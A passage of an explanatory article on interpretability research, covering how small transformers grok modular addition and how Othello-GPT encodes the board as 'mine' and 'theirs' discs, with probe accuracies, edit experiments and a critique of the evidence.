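The first objection is right if the output directions are the only evidence. A network can be correct without using just ten of them, but one that does use ten could still form the sum in more than one way. Attention provides stronger evidence, because products at frequencies 35 and 52 can be traced to the weights of specific heads. For the MLP, Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activations and showed that the neurons contain the right products. They did not derive those formulas from the weights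 that feed the neurons, so how the ReLU produces each product remained largely unexplained.

Several smaller details also remained unexplained. The other 79 neurons did not meet the 85% threshold for any one frequency. The embedding stores frequency 31, but later parts of the network barely use it. Removing the connection around the MLP roughly triples or quadruples the loss, depending on whether it is replaced with its average or with zero.

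### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network, when accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. To do this, they defined two measurements based on the Fourier transform of the logits.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. To compute it, the researchers keep the constant and the 20 wave products that make up the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*), and set everything else in the logits to zero. A low restricted loss means that the algorithm already works, even if something else in the network is obscuring its output.

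To calculate excluded loss, the researchers do the opposite, removing only the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. A memorised answer is a spike at one pair of inputs, and a spike spreads evenly over all frequencies, so deleting a few of them hardly affects it. Excluded loss therefore stays low if the network gets its training answers from memory, but is high if it computes them with the algorithm.

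### The three phases of training

The two measurements divide the training of the main network into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

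During memorisation, the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the loss on both training and unseen pairs stays flat, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network is starting to compute answers it had previously only memorised. The sum of its squared weights falls at the same time, and Nanda and colleagues took this as a sign that weight decay drives the change.

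The algorithm doesn't yet improve performance on unseen pairs because the memorising part of the network still strongly favours wrong answers there. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, which removed most of this interference, accuracy improved earlier than in the intact network. In the cleanup phase, the weights shrink sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappear and the loss on unseen pairs drops. Grokking therefore comes after the network has formed the algorithm.

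The other four networks went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

These measurements require the key frequencies, which are only known after training. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that doesn't need them, which computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, but it still requires knowing that the solution will be periodic. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

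Experiments with different training conditions supported the idea that weight decay helps the algorithm form. Without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, so the algorithm apparently did not form. Dropout also produced grokking in all three runs at each of two settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. The researchers explained that a memorised solution becomes more complex with every added pair, while the complexity of the general algorithm stays the same.

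### Grokking as competition between circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions. A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. In this account, grokking happens when a network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising circuit slowly, but the generalising circuit is more efficient. Weight decay then gradually shifts the network from memorising to generalising.

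The theory implies that memorising is more efficient when the training set is smaller than some critical size. A network that has already grokked should therefore lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this on addition mod 113 and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell to near zero. As the theory predicted, the training set size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

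The theory allowed networks to settle at middling accuracy near the critical size, but did not require it. A search for such networks found at least 6 clear cases in 200 training runs.

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that the theory is incomplete because it relies on weight decay, and grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent itself may also tend to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly.

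Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to refute the idea that weight decay drives the cleanup. They trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus. The new networks generalised without weight decay, even as their weights grew. But networks trained with neither weight decay nor imitation did not grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that imitation can also lead a network to a general solution, but it is weaker evidence about what weight decay does in ordinary training.

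Other recent work still gives weight decay a central role. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, divided training after memorisation into two stages of generalisation, driven by the competition between reducing the loss and shrinking the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared rules for updating the weights. Standard backpropagation, which follows the gradient of the loss, produced grokking on modular addition. Several rules that do not follow the gradient fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on unseen pairs for 15,000 epochs. The proposed reason is that these rules can maintain weights that do not affect the training answers and that weight decay would otherwise remove.

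## The first Othello study, 2022: board states that only a nonlinear probe could read

Li and colleagues published their study of Othello-GPT in October 2022, two months after the blog post on modular addition, to provide evidence in a dispute about language models. Some researchers argued that a system trained only to guess the next word learns only surface statistics, which are correlations with no model of the process that produced the text. Others had found signs that language models represent simple concepts such as colours and directions.

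Kenneth Li, the study's first author, explained the question in *Do Large Language models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) with a story by his co-author Martin Wattenberg. Two friends play Othello beside an open window, calling out each move. A crow outside, which can't see the board, starts calling out moves that are nearly always legal. It might have picked up patterns in the calls. Then one of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The other player rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The study similarly used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model, and interventions to change it.

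In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games. Its predictions suggested that it kept track of the board, but the researchers did not examine how it might represent the board internally. Li and colleagues chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise.

### Training and illegal moves

Li and colleagues trained versions of Othello-GPT on two collections of games. The championship collection had about 140,000 games between human experts, taken from two websites, and 80% of them were used for training. The synthetic collection had 20 million training games made of random legal moves. Unlike game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which have the board and the rules built in, Othello-GPT had only the lists of moves to learn from.

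To measure how well the network had learned the rules, the researchers checked, at every move of games left out of training, whether its most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version may have done worse than the synthetic one because it had less than 1% as many games to learn from, or because experts avoid many moves that the rules allow.

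A network could in principle score well by memorising games. To check for this, the researchers made a new training set of 20 million games that used only three of Black's four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Different move orders can lead to the same position, so some of the test boards had probably occurred in training. Li and colleagues replied that memorising boards rather than sequences would itself support the idea that the network represents the board. The test doesn't rule out a large set of statistical shortcuts, though, since those could also work on new games. To check for them, the researchers had to examine the activations.

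### What the probes could read

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. They trained linear and two-layer nonlinear probes after every layer on four fifths of the saved activations and tested them on the rest.

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on 52.95% of squares. (A footnote in the paper gives its error as 47%, but that is roughly the share of squares that are empty. The number of empty squares falls from 59 after the first move to 1 near the end, so it averages about 30 out of 64.)

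The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
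| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues repeated the training 100 times with different random seeds, and the results varied by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

The linear probes did worse than an error of 20% might suggest. Someone who knew which squares were filled and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. Both kinds of probe had a similar error rate on the network with random weights. It is easy to tell from the list of moves which squares are filled, so most of the difficulty is in the colours. If all their mistakes were about colour, the best linear probe would get nearly two discs in five wrong, and the best nonlinear probe about one in thirty.

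On the synthetic network, the nonlinear probes became steadily more accurate up to layer 7, as expected if the network computes the board state over several layers. The linear probes were most accurate at layer 3 and slightly less accurate at later layers. Nonlinear probes with more hidden units were more accurate. Those of moderate size did best on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network needs time to represent a change and later partly loses that information.

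They also looked for the shape of the board in the probes' weights. Each square's probe has a vector of weights, and they plotted the 64 vectors in three dimensions, joining the vectors of neighbouring squares. For the nonlinear probes on the synthetic network, the plot looked like a grid, which The Gradient compares to a cloth draped over a ball. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because probes on the network with random weights also produced a grid, though a jumbled one.

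### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board that the probes read, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, and checked whether the network's predicted moves changed to suit it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game as far as a chosen layer and take the residual stream *x* at the latest move.
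2. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as black in place of white. Call the resulting board *B*′.
3. Measure the loss *L* between the probe's output and *B*′. Then hold the probe's weights fixed and adjust the activation by gradient descent: *x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*. After enough of these small steps, the probe's output shows the new board.
4. Return the changed vector to the network, run the next layer, and repeat the edit there. Continue to the last layer.
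5. Compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on *B*′.

Step 3 uses the same calculation as ordinary probe training, but it keeps the probe's weights fixed and adjusts the activations to fit them.

The researchers must repeat the edit in step 4 because they change only the latest position, and attention can still bring in information from earlier positions, where the old board is intact. In one game, they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and one layer later the probe showed its original colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the new colour persisted.

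Starting the edits at layer 5 worked best. In earlier layers the network has not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, and editing only the last layers leaves too little computation afterward to change the prediction.

The position after C5, C4, E3 and F4, described earlier, shows what a successful edit must do. Black is next to play and has six legal moves: B3, C3, D3, F3, G3 and G5. Suppose the researcher changes the black disc on E5 to white. G3 becomes illegal, because it relied on E5 as the far end of a line. E6 and F5 become legal, because each now traps the disc on E5. The network should therefore stop predicting G3, start predicting E6 and F5, and keep predicting the other five moves.

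To score a case, Li and colleagues counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board. With seven legal moves, the threshold is about 7%. The error is the number of illegal moves predicted plus the number of legal moves missed. In this example, a network that ignored the edit would make three errors.

They ran 1,000 cases on boards that can arise in play and another 1,000 on boards that no legal game can reach.

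| Boards | Average errors if the predictions don't change | Average errors after editing through nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.23 | 0.22 |
| Unreachable | 1.76 | 0.18 |

The Gradient gives an even lower average of 0.12 errors after editing. Edits through the linear probes produced more errors than no edit.

A board with two separate blocks of discs, for example, is unreachable, because every new disc in Othello must go next to an existing one. Unreachable boards test whether the network represents the board itself or only a summary of the moves so far, which the probe translates into a board. A summary of moves could not represent an unreachable board, because no sequence of moves leads to one. The network's predictions were about as good on these boards as on the others.

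The researchers also flipped each disc in turn and recorded how far the probability of a given move fell, to see which discs the prediction depended on. They called the result a latent saliency map. For the synthetic network, the discs that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the championship network, many other discs mattered too, as they would for a player thinking about strategy.

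When a move trapped several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one showed up as important in the maps. This odd pattern comes from the rules. If one of the other trapped discs changes colour, it becomes the far end of a shorter line and the move stays legal.

### The nonlinear reading and its main doubt

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Nonlinear probes had succeeded where linear ones failed. The edits supported this conclusion most strongly, because the network responded correctly to changes that only the nonlinear probes could specify.

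The experiments are better evidence that the model represents the board than that this representation is nonlinear, because the probe's hidden layer may have computed the colours itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda gave the extreme case of a very powerful probe that extracts the list of moves from the activations and computes the whole board from that list.

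The network with random weights makes that extreme case unlikely, because its activations still contain traces of the moves, yet the nonlinear probes did little better on it than the linear ones. But the comparison doesn't rule out a milder version, in which the trained network might compute a few simpler quantities and store each as a direction, and the probe combines them into "black" or "white". A network with random weights would not have computed those quantities, so probing it couldn't reveal the problem.

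The edits can't show whether the probe combines simpler quantities either. If it does, gradient descent would change those quantities until the probe's output flipped. The network's predicted moves would then change correctly if it uses the same quantities. The failure of the linear edits adds little evidence, because a probe that misreads so many colours is unlikely to provide a useful direction.

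Another reason Nanda was suspicious of gradient descent was that it can push a network far from its normal operation. He still thought the interventions gave very strong evidence that the probe had found something real that the network used. He expected a linear representation of simpler features, but considered the interventions moderate evidence against this. He wrote that he would have become notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability if the representation had turned out to be nonlinear, because so much of the field's work relies on reading features as directions.

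Li's co-author David Bau had also expected a linear probe to work. Bau (2026) told a class at Northeastern University that he had urged Li to use one and that Li had tried very hard. He presented the study as a personal lesson in how to do probing wrong, and regretted that they had not tested the linear probes on a subset of the data. A slide for the class, in Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), explains why they used nonlinear probes: "We needed to use MLPs to make the point".

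Bau argued that a better score can be worse evidence, and compared a nonlinear probe to a pocket calculator in a maths test. Everyone may get full marks, but the marks no longer show what the students know. He recommended a control task, a check that Hewitt and Liang had proposed in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, for instance by assigning each word a random part of speech. If the probe learns those labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy may reflect its own capacity to learn. This check is good at catching a probe that memorises, but it would be less likely to catch one that combines quantities the network really has, because random labels don't reward that combination.

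Two researchers had disagreed about the question before anyone resolved it. Nanda heard about their discussion second-hand, after he had done his own experiments. As he understood it, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had recorded a prediction that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network's representation was truly nonlinear.

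Researchers could confirm Olah's view by finding the simpler quantities and reading them with linear probes. Refuting it would have been much harder, because after any failed search they could try other quantities. Nanda found that linear probes worked once the labels were "mine" and "theirs", and Wattenberg co-authored the 2023 paper in which Nanda and colleagues reported the linear encoding.

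## The discovery that the Othello network encodes "mine" and "theirs", 2023

Nanda found the probe labels "mine" and "theirs" while trying to explain why a single neuron mattered so much in a single game. He posted his results in March 2023 with an account of what he tried, in order, including the unsuccessful steps. The main work took about 20 hours over two and a half days and used the Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on random legal games. He described the account as somewhat stylised and could not recall exactly how the decisive idea came to him, so it is more reliable on which experiments he ran than on what prompted them.

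### Missed clues in the attention heads

Nanda knew nothing about Othello when he started, so he spent up to an hour playing against a computer. His main plan was to work out how one of the existing nonlinear probes reached its answers. That looked tedious, so he began with the network's output instead.

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so he could calculate how much each one contributed directly to the logit of a given move. In the games he checked, the MLPs in the sixth and seventh layers and the attention heads in the eighth contributed most. He then plotted which positions the attention heads attended to, but got stuck.

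Some of the heads attended only to moves of the same parity as the current one. They therefore attended only to the moves of whichever player had just moved, not to those of a fixed colour. Nanda later called this his first hint and admitted that he had not noticed it. He missed it again when he compared attention patterns between two similar games, though in hindsight he could see alternating bands in the plot.

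He had expected attention heads to be easier to interpret than MLP neurons, but found the reverse. He could relate a neuron to the position on the board but had no good way to think about a list of past moves.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) sorted the heads of an eight-layer Othello network by the moves they attend to. "Mine" heads attend to the earlier moves of the player about to move, and "theirs" heads attend to the opponent's. They classified about three quarters of the heads in the second layer, and nearly all of those in the third and fourth, as one of these two types. The heads alone don't show how the network encodes discs, because a disc may have changed colour since a player placed it. But anyone who had asked why so many heads skip every other move would have had a reason to try labelling discs "mine" and "theirs".

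### Two games that differ in one move

Nanda turned to activation patching, which needs two inputs that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are awkward to construct in Othello because changing an early move usually makes some later moves illegal, so he settled for changing only the last move.

He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and replaced the final move, H0, with G0. The next player could legally move to C0 after H0 but not after G0, so he scored each patch by its effect on the logit for C0. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the patch fully restored the logit from the H0 game. (Nanda numbers columns and layers from 0, so his C0 is the square that Li and colleagues call C1, and his "layer 5" is the sixth of eight.)

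When he patched whole layers, the MLPs in the first, sixth and seventh layers stood out. Only about ten individual neurons differed much between the two games in their direct contribution to C0's logit. Two of these, both in the last layer, nearly cancelled each other, at +2.43 and −2.47.

Othello-GPT has about 16,000 MLP neurons, and testing them all would have been slow, so Nanda patched only those whose activations had changed most. He first copied the activations of single neurons from the G0 game into the H0 game. No single neuron he tested was necessary to keep C0 legal. This did not surprise him much, because the network had been trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy.

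Copying in the other direction, by contrast, revealed several neurons with a sizeable effect. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393), restored 75% of the difference alone. This was considerably more than its direct contribution to C0's logit, so part of its effect must have passed through later layers. Nanda dropped his other lines of work and asked what this neuron responds to.

### Neuron L5N1393 and the flipped board

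He ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and collected the 30 moves on which the neuron was most active. Some of the boards had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, while others had the colors reversed. When he plotted the neuron's activity through whole games, it tended to fire on every other move, but these were Black's turns in some games and White's in others.

Both observations make sense if the neuron responds when D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player to move. If D1 stays white and E2 stays black for several moves, this pattern is present on Black's turns and absent on White's. In a game with the colours reversed, it is present on White's turns instead.

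To summarise the 30 boards, Nanda scored each square 1 for black, 0 for empty and −1 for white, and took the average. Averaging hides the pattern, because a square that is black on half the boards and white on the other half averages 0, like a square that is always empty. He then tried reversing the colours on every other move by multiplying the scores by an alternating sequence of 1s and −1s.

The new average was 1 on D1 and −1 on E2. With the signs he used, this meant that on all the boards, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the mover's own.

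This combination is useful because C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so a player who owns E2 can trap an opposing disc on D1 by moving to C0. The neuron also raises the logit for C0, so it appears to detect one particular way for that move to be legal. This may also be why changing the last move from H0 to G0 had such a large effect. G0, F1 and E2 lie on another diagonal, so a move to G0 can flip the disc on E2, leaving the player who would move to C0 without a disc at the far end of the line.

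Nanda looked at the boards that most activated a few more neurons in each layer and found other neurons with a clear pattern on the flipped board but none on the ordinary one. After briefly looking at another neuron, he wrote in his notes, "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

The neuron fits this description only partly. Once he had a working probe, Nanda compared its directions with the neuron's input weights. The weights matched C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine, and the probe's directions accounted for 64% of them. He then plotted the neuron's activations over many games for boards with and without the pattern. Almost all the high activations came from boards with the pattern, but so did many negative ones. The pattern is therefore nearly necessary for strong activation, but not sufficient.

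The neuron also slightly raises the logit for D1, which is odd if it fires when D1 is already occupied. Nanda thought the neuron might respond to a narrower version of the pattern, but he didn't settle the question. He could test his idea about the probes directly without knowing the answer.

### The first linear probes

Nanda was late for work, so he trained a linear probe without first checking more neurons, which would have been the careful next step. It was the first probe he had ever trained. He guessed the training settings and chose the seventh layer because it seemed late enough to be safe.

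He also avoided writing code to relabel the discs by keeping the labels black, white and empty, and training one probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered ones. Within each set the same player always moves next, so "black" always means "mine" in one set and "theirs" in the other. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate.

The two probes found directions that were nearly the negatives of each other, which supports the relative encoding. If the network had a fixed direction for black and another for white, both probes should have found the same directions. The odd-move probe could also read the boards on even moves fairly well once Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" labels, although it made more mistakes in the corners. It also worked on the output of the fifth layer with no further training, and less well on the fourth and eighth.

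Nanda's test was easier than the original in one respect. He left out the first and last five moves of each game because the network behaved strangely there. On the first move, for instance, the norm of the residual stream was about 20 times as large as on any other. He believed that Li and colleagues had used the full games.

### The first edits

Nanda then used the probe to change the board. For a given square, he took the difference between the probe's "mine" and "theirs" directions and scaled it to length 1. Call this vector *d*. The dot product *x*·*d* measures where the residual stream *x* lies between "theirs" and "mine". He reversed this value with the update

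*x* ← *x* − (1 + *s*)(*x*·*d*)*d*,

where *s* sets the size of the change. With *s* = 1, the new value is exactly the negative of the old one. He applied this once, after the fifth layer, and on his first attempt the predicted moves changed largely as they should for a board with that disc flipped.

Later attempts went less smoothly. The best value of *s* varied, and he tried values from 0 to 16. In one game the edit failed when applied after the fifth layer but worked when applied after the fourth. When he flipped two discs at once, the predictions moved in the right direction, but only weakly.

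Moves that became legal through an edit were also less probable than those that were legal all along. In these games an ordinary legal move had a log probability of about −2, or 14%, and an illegal one about −11, or 1 in 60,000. Nanda argued that raising a move's log probability from −11 to −4, or about 2%, would still be a major effect.

Nanda called the edits the weakest part of his investigation. They were a handful of case studies with no systematic benchmark. He reported the first few he tried rather than picking out the best ones. He was confident in the main results but expected errors in the finer details.

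### How much was luck

Nanda also wrote that he had probably been "pretty lucky" in how well the project went, and warned against drawing general lessons from one example. Similar fast projects he tried afterwards went much less well.

Luck certainly played a part. He picked an arbitrary game and an arbitrary replacement move, and the difference between them ran largely through one readable neuron, L5N1393. Another pair of games might have led to a neuron with no clear pattern, or to no single neuron at all. But he could also have found the pattern elsewhere, since it appeared in other neurons and in the attention heads he had looked at twice. His prior belief probably mattered as much as the neuron did. He already suspected that the nonlinear probe was combining simpler features, so an alternating pattern gave him something to try. Someone satisfied with the nonlinear result might have seen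 it only as a curiosity.

### The wording, and a precedent in Go

Nanda first thought of the two kinds of disc as belonging to the "next" and the "previous" player. Olah later suggested "my" and "their" colour, which Nanda found cleaner. Other terms have appeared since. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), for example, calls the board "egocentric" and labels the discs "current" and "opponent".

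Nanda also learned that the researcher Haoxing Du had made the same observation about a network that plays Go. A note in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the open-source program Leela Zero, explains that the network has no concept of black or white stones, only of its own stones and its opponent's.

Leela Zero's resemblance to Othello-GPT is weaker than it looks, because Leela Zero's input already separates the current player's stones from the opponent's. The input consists of 18 grids. Eight mark the stones of the player to move over the last eight positions, eight mark the opponent's stones over the same positions, and two indicate which colour moves next. Leela Zero's developers copied this format from AlphaGo Zero, with one small change. Othello-GPT received no board and learned the relative encoding in training.

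The Go format does show that the idea was available, since engineers had already chosen "mine" and "theirs" as a convenient way to describe a board to a network that plays both sides. The encoding is also convenient for Othello, where the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A program that works with "mine" and "theirs" therefore needs one rule for legal moves, rather than separate rules for black and white. Nanda and colleagues conceded that, in hindsight, the relative encoding is "perfectly 'sensible'" for this network.

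### Systematic probes

In their 2023 paper, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the case studies with larger tests on the same trained network. Andrew Lee ran all the experiments, so a second person also checked Nanda's weekend work.

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" for all moves at once. The training data contained 3.5 million games, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. They tested the probes on 1,000 other games. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly and uses the paper's labels for the stages of the network.

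| Stage | Linear probe, black/white | Nonlinear probe, black/white | Linear probe, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| *x*¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| *x*² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| *x*³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| *x*⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| *x*⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| *x*⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| *x*⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

At its best, the linear probe for black and white gets about 16 of the 64 squares wrong. The nonlinear probe gets a little under one wrong per board. With the relative labels "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards.

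The columns don't seem to line up exactly. The paper defines *x*⁰ as the residual stream before the first layer, but a probe there could tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time, so a probe could hardly score 90.9% on the harder task of also identifying the owner. The mine/yours figures probably start after the first layer, and the other two sets start before it. Moving the mine/yours figures down one row would reduce their lead over the nonlinear probe at most stages, but they would still be ahead wherever both are available.

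Nanda and colleagues included two further baselines. Choosing the most common state of each square at each move, with no access to the network, gave 61.8%. A linear probe on a network with random weights gave only 34% to 37%. The second figure is suspiciously low, since answering "empty" every time would score about 47%, and Li and colleagues had got over 70% from linear probes on a random network. Such a low baseline makes the trained network look better than a fair comparison would.

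*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a stricter comparison between two linear probes. One received only features of the move list that record which discs the players had placed, ignoring every flip. The other received the network's activations.

| Labels | From placed discs alone | From the network's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| Mine/theirs/empty | 80.8% | 98.6% |

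The linear probe trained on the old labels gets nothing from the network that it could not get from a record of the placed discs. With the new labels, it gains almost 18 percentage points, which requires information about flips. This comparison is better evidence than the random network because it distinguishes what the network has computed from what the probe could easily extract from the moves.

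A linear probe might still have found only one of several copies of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test for this. A probe at layer 5, trained on 50,000 games, was 99.4% accurate. The researchers then deleted its directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, which they took as proof that the representation is unique. The result makes a second linear copy at that layer unlikely. But unless the measure gives the three answers equal weight, 33% is again below the score for always answering "empty", so the new probe may have failed partly for some other reason.

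### Interventions by adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues tested their edits on the same type of benchmark as Li and colleagues, with 1,000 cases. They flipped a disc by adding a vector of fixed size in the "mine" or "yours" direction. The size of Nanda's first edits had depended on the existing value in that direction, and he had suggested trying a fixed size instead.

They also tested erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried. The table gives the average number of errors per board.

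| Change | No edit | Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If the changed board has *N* legal moves, the test compares them with the network's *N* most probable moves. Each illegal move in that list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 therefore means that at most one board in 20 had any error at all. (For the gradient method, Li and colleagues first published a figure of 0.22, and Li later gave 0.12.)

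The difference of 0.02 between the methods is too small to matter for flipped discs, and Nanda and colleagues described them as equally effective. Their edit is simpler and much easier to interpret, because they knew exactly what they had added. The network's response matched the meaning they had assigned to the vector, which also answers the objection that a probe may read information that the network ignores.

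The single edit from Nanda's case studies did not work as a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed reliably only when they added the vector at enough layers. They suggested that later layers may still use information about the old board that earlier layers had written to the residual stream, or that the network may partly repair the change, as some language models do after an intervention.

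### A second network, and a very small one

Hazineh and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 on an eight-layer network that they trained themselves. They credited Nanda's post with pointing to a linear encoding but said it lacked "an interpretable representation", although Nanda had already explained the directions in the post as "my colour" and "their colour".

Their linear probes for the new labels were 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% accurate from the sixth layer on. For the old labels, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% throughout. Their results for the new labels are within 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' at every layer, so the relative encoding is evidently not an accident of one training run.

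They used a different kind of edit. From one position, they considered two possible next moves. They ran the network on the second move, then changed the activations at a single layer so that the probe's output matched the board after the first move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its logits should move toward those for the first move. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were at or near their most accurate.

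Hazineh and colleagues suggested that the network might rely only on surface statistics late in a game. But when Nanda and colleagues tested 1,000 positions after move 30 with their own method, adding a vector still reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The two experiments edit different numbers of layers and measure success differently, so a weak effect from a single-layer edit doesn't show that the network has stopped using the board.

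Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read "mine" and "theirs" from its activations about as accurately as from the first layer of the large network. Yet in one-layer networks, editing the board encoded in the activations did not change the predictions in the expected way. In a network with four layers and one head, such edits changed the predictions much as they had in the large network.

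Hazineh and colleagues concluded that one-layer networks encode the board but don't use it to choose moves. The experiment tests that claim poorly if it edits the board after the only layer. Only the output matrix remains at that point, and it cannot compute which lines of discs a changed board would contain. The network could still use an earlier encoding of the board, between the attention head and the MLP, which this edit would not change.

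## Why probes for black and white failed

The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained to identify black and white discs got at least one square in five wrong, even though Othello-GPT has the information needed to work out the colours. For each square, it encodes as a direction whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. It must also have information about whose turn it is, because some of its attention heads attend only to every other move. But colour is the product of ownership and turn, and a linear probe can't multiply the two because it only computes a weighted sum.

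### Colour as a product

For any disc, let *m* be +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is theirs, from the side of the player to move. Let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

*c* = *m* × *t*.

All four combinations occur in the first two moves of the opening described earlier, Black C5 and White C4.

| Position | Disc | *m* | *t* | *c* = *m* × *t* |
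|---|---|---|---|---|
| After White C4, Black to move | D5 | +1 (mine) | +1 | +1 (black) |
| After White C4, Black to move | D4 | −1 (theirs) | +1 | −1 (white) |
| After Black C5, White to move | E4 | +1 (mine) | −1 | −1 (white) |
| After Black C5, White to move | D5 | −1 (theirs) | −1 | +1 (black) |

Ownership alone gives no clue to the colour, because one of the two "mine" discs is black and the other is white, and the same goes for "theirs". The turn alone gives none either. Multiplying *c* by *m* in each row gives 1, 1, −1, −1, and multiplying *c* by *t* gives 1, −1, 1, −1. Both lists add up to zero. If the four cases are equally common, *c* is therefore uncorrelated with *m*, with *t*, and with any weighted sum

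*s* = α*m* + β*t* + γ.

A linear probe converts a sum like this into a probability that the disc is black. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of log(1 + *e*<sup>−*cs*</sup>). With every weight at zero, the probe always outputs 50% and its loss is log 2. No other weights give a lower loss. Because *cs* averages zero, confidence in right answers is matched by equal confidence in wrong ones, and a confident wrong answer raises the loss more than an equally confident right answer lowers it. Training therefore leaves the probe at chance.

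A rule that calls a disc black only when *m* + *t* is greater than 1 would still get three of the four cases right. But it is wrong about every opposing disc on White's turns, and a probe that followed it with any confidence would have a loss above log 2, so training does not settle on it.

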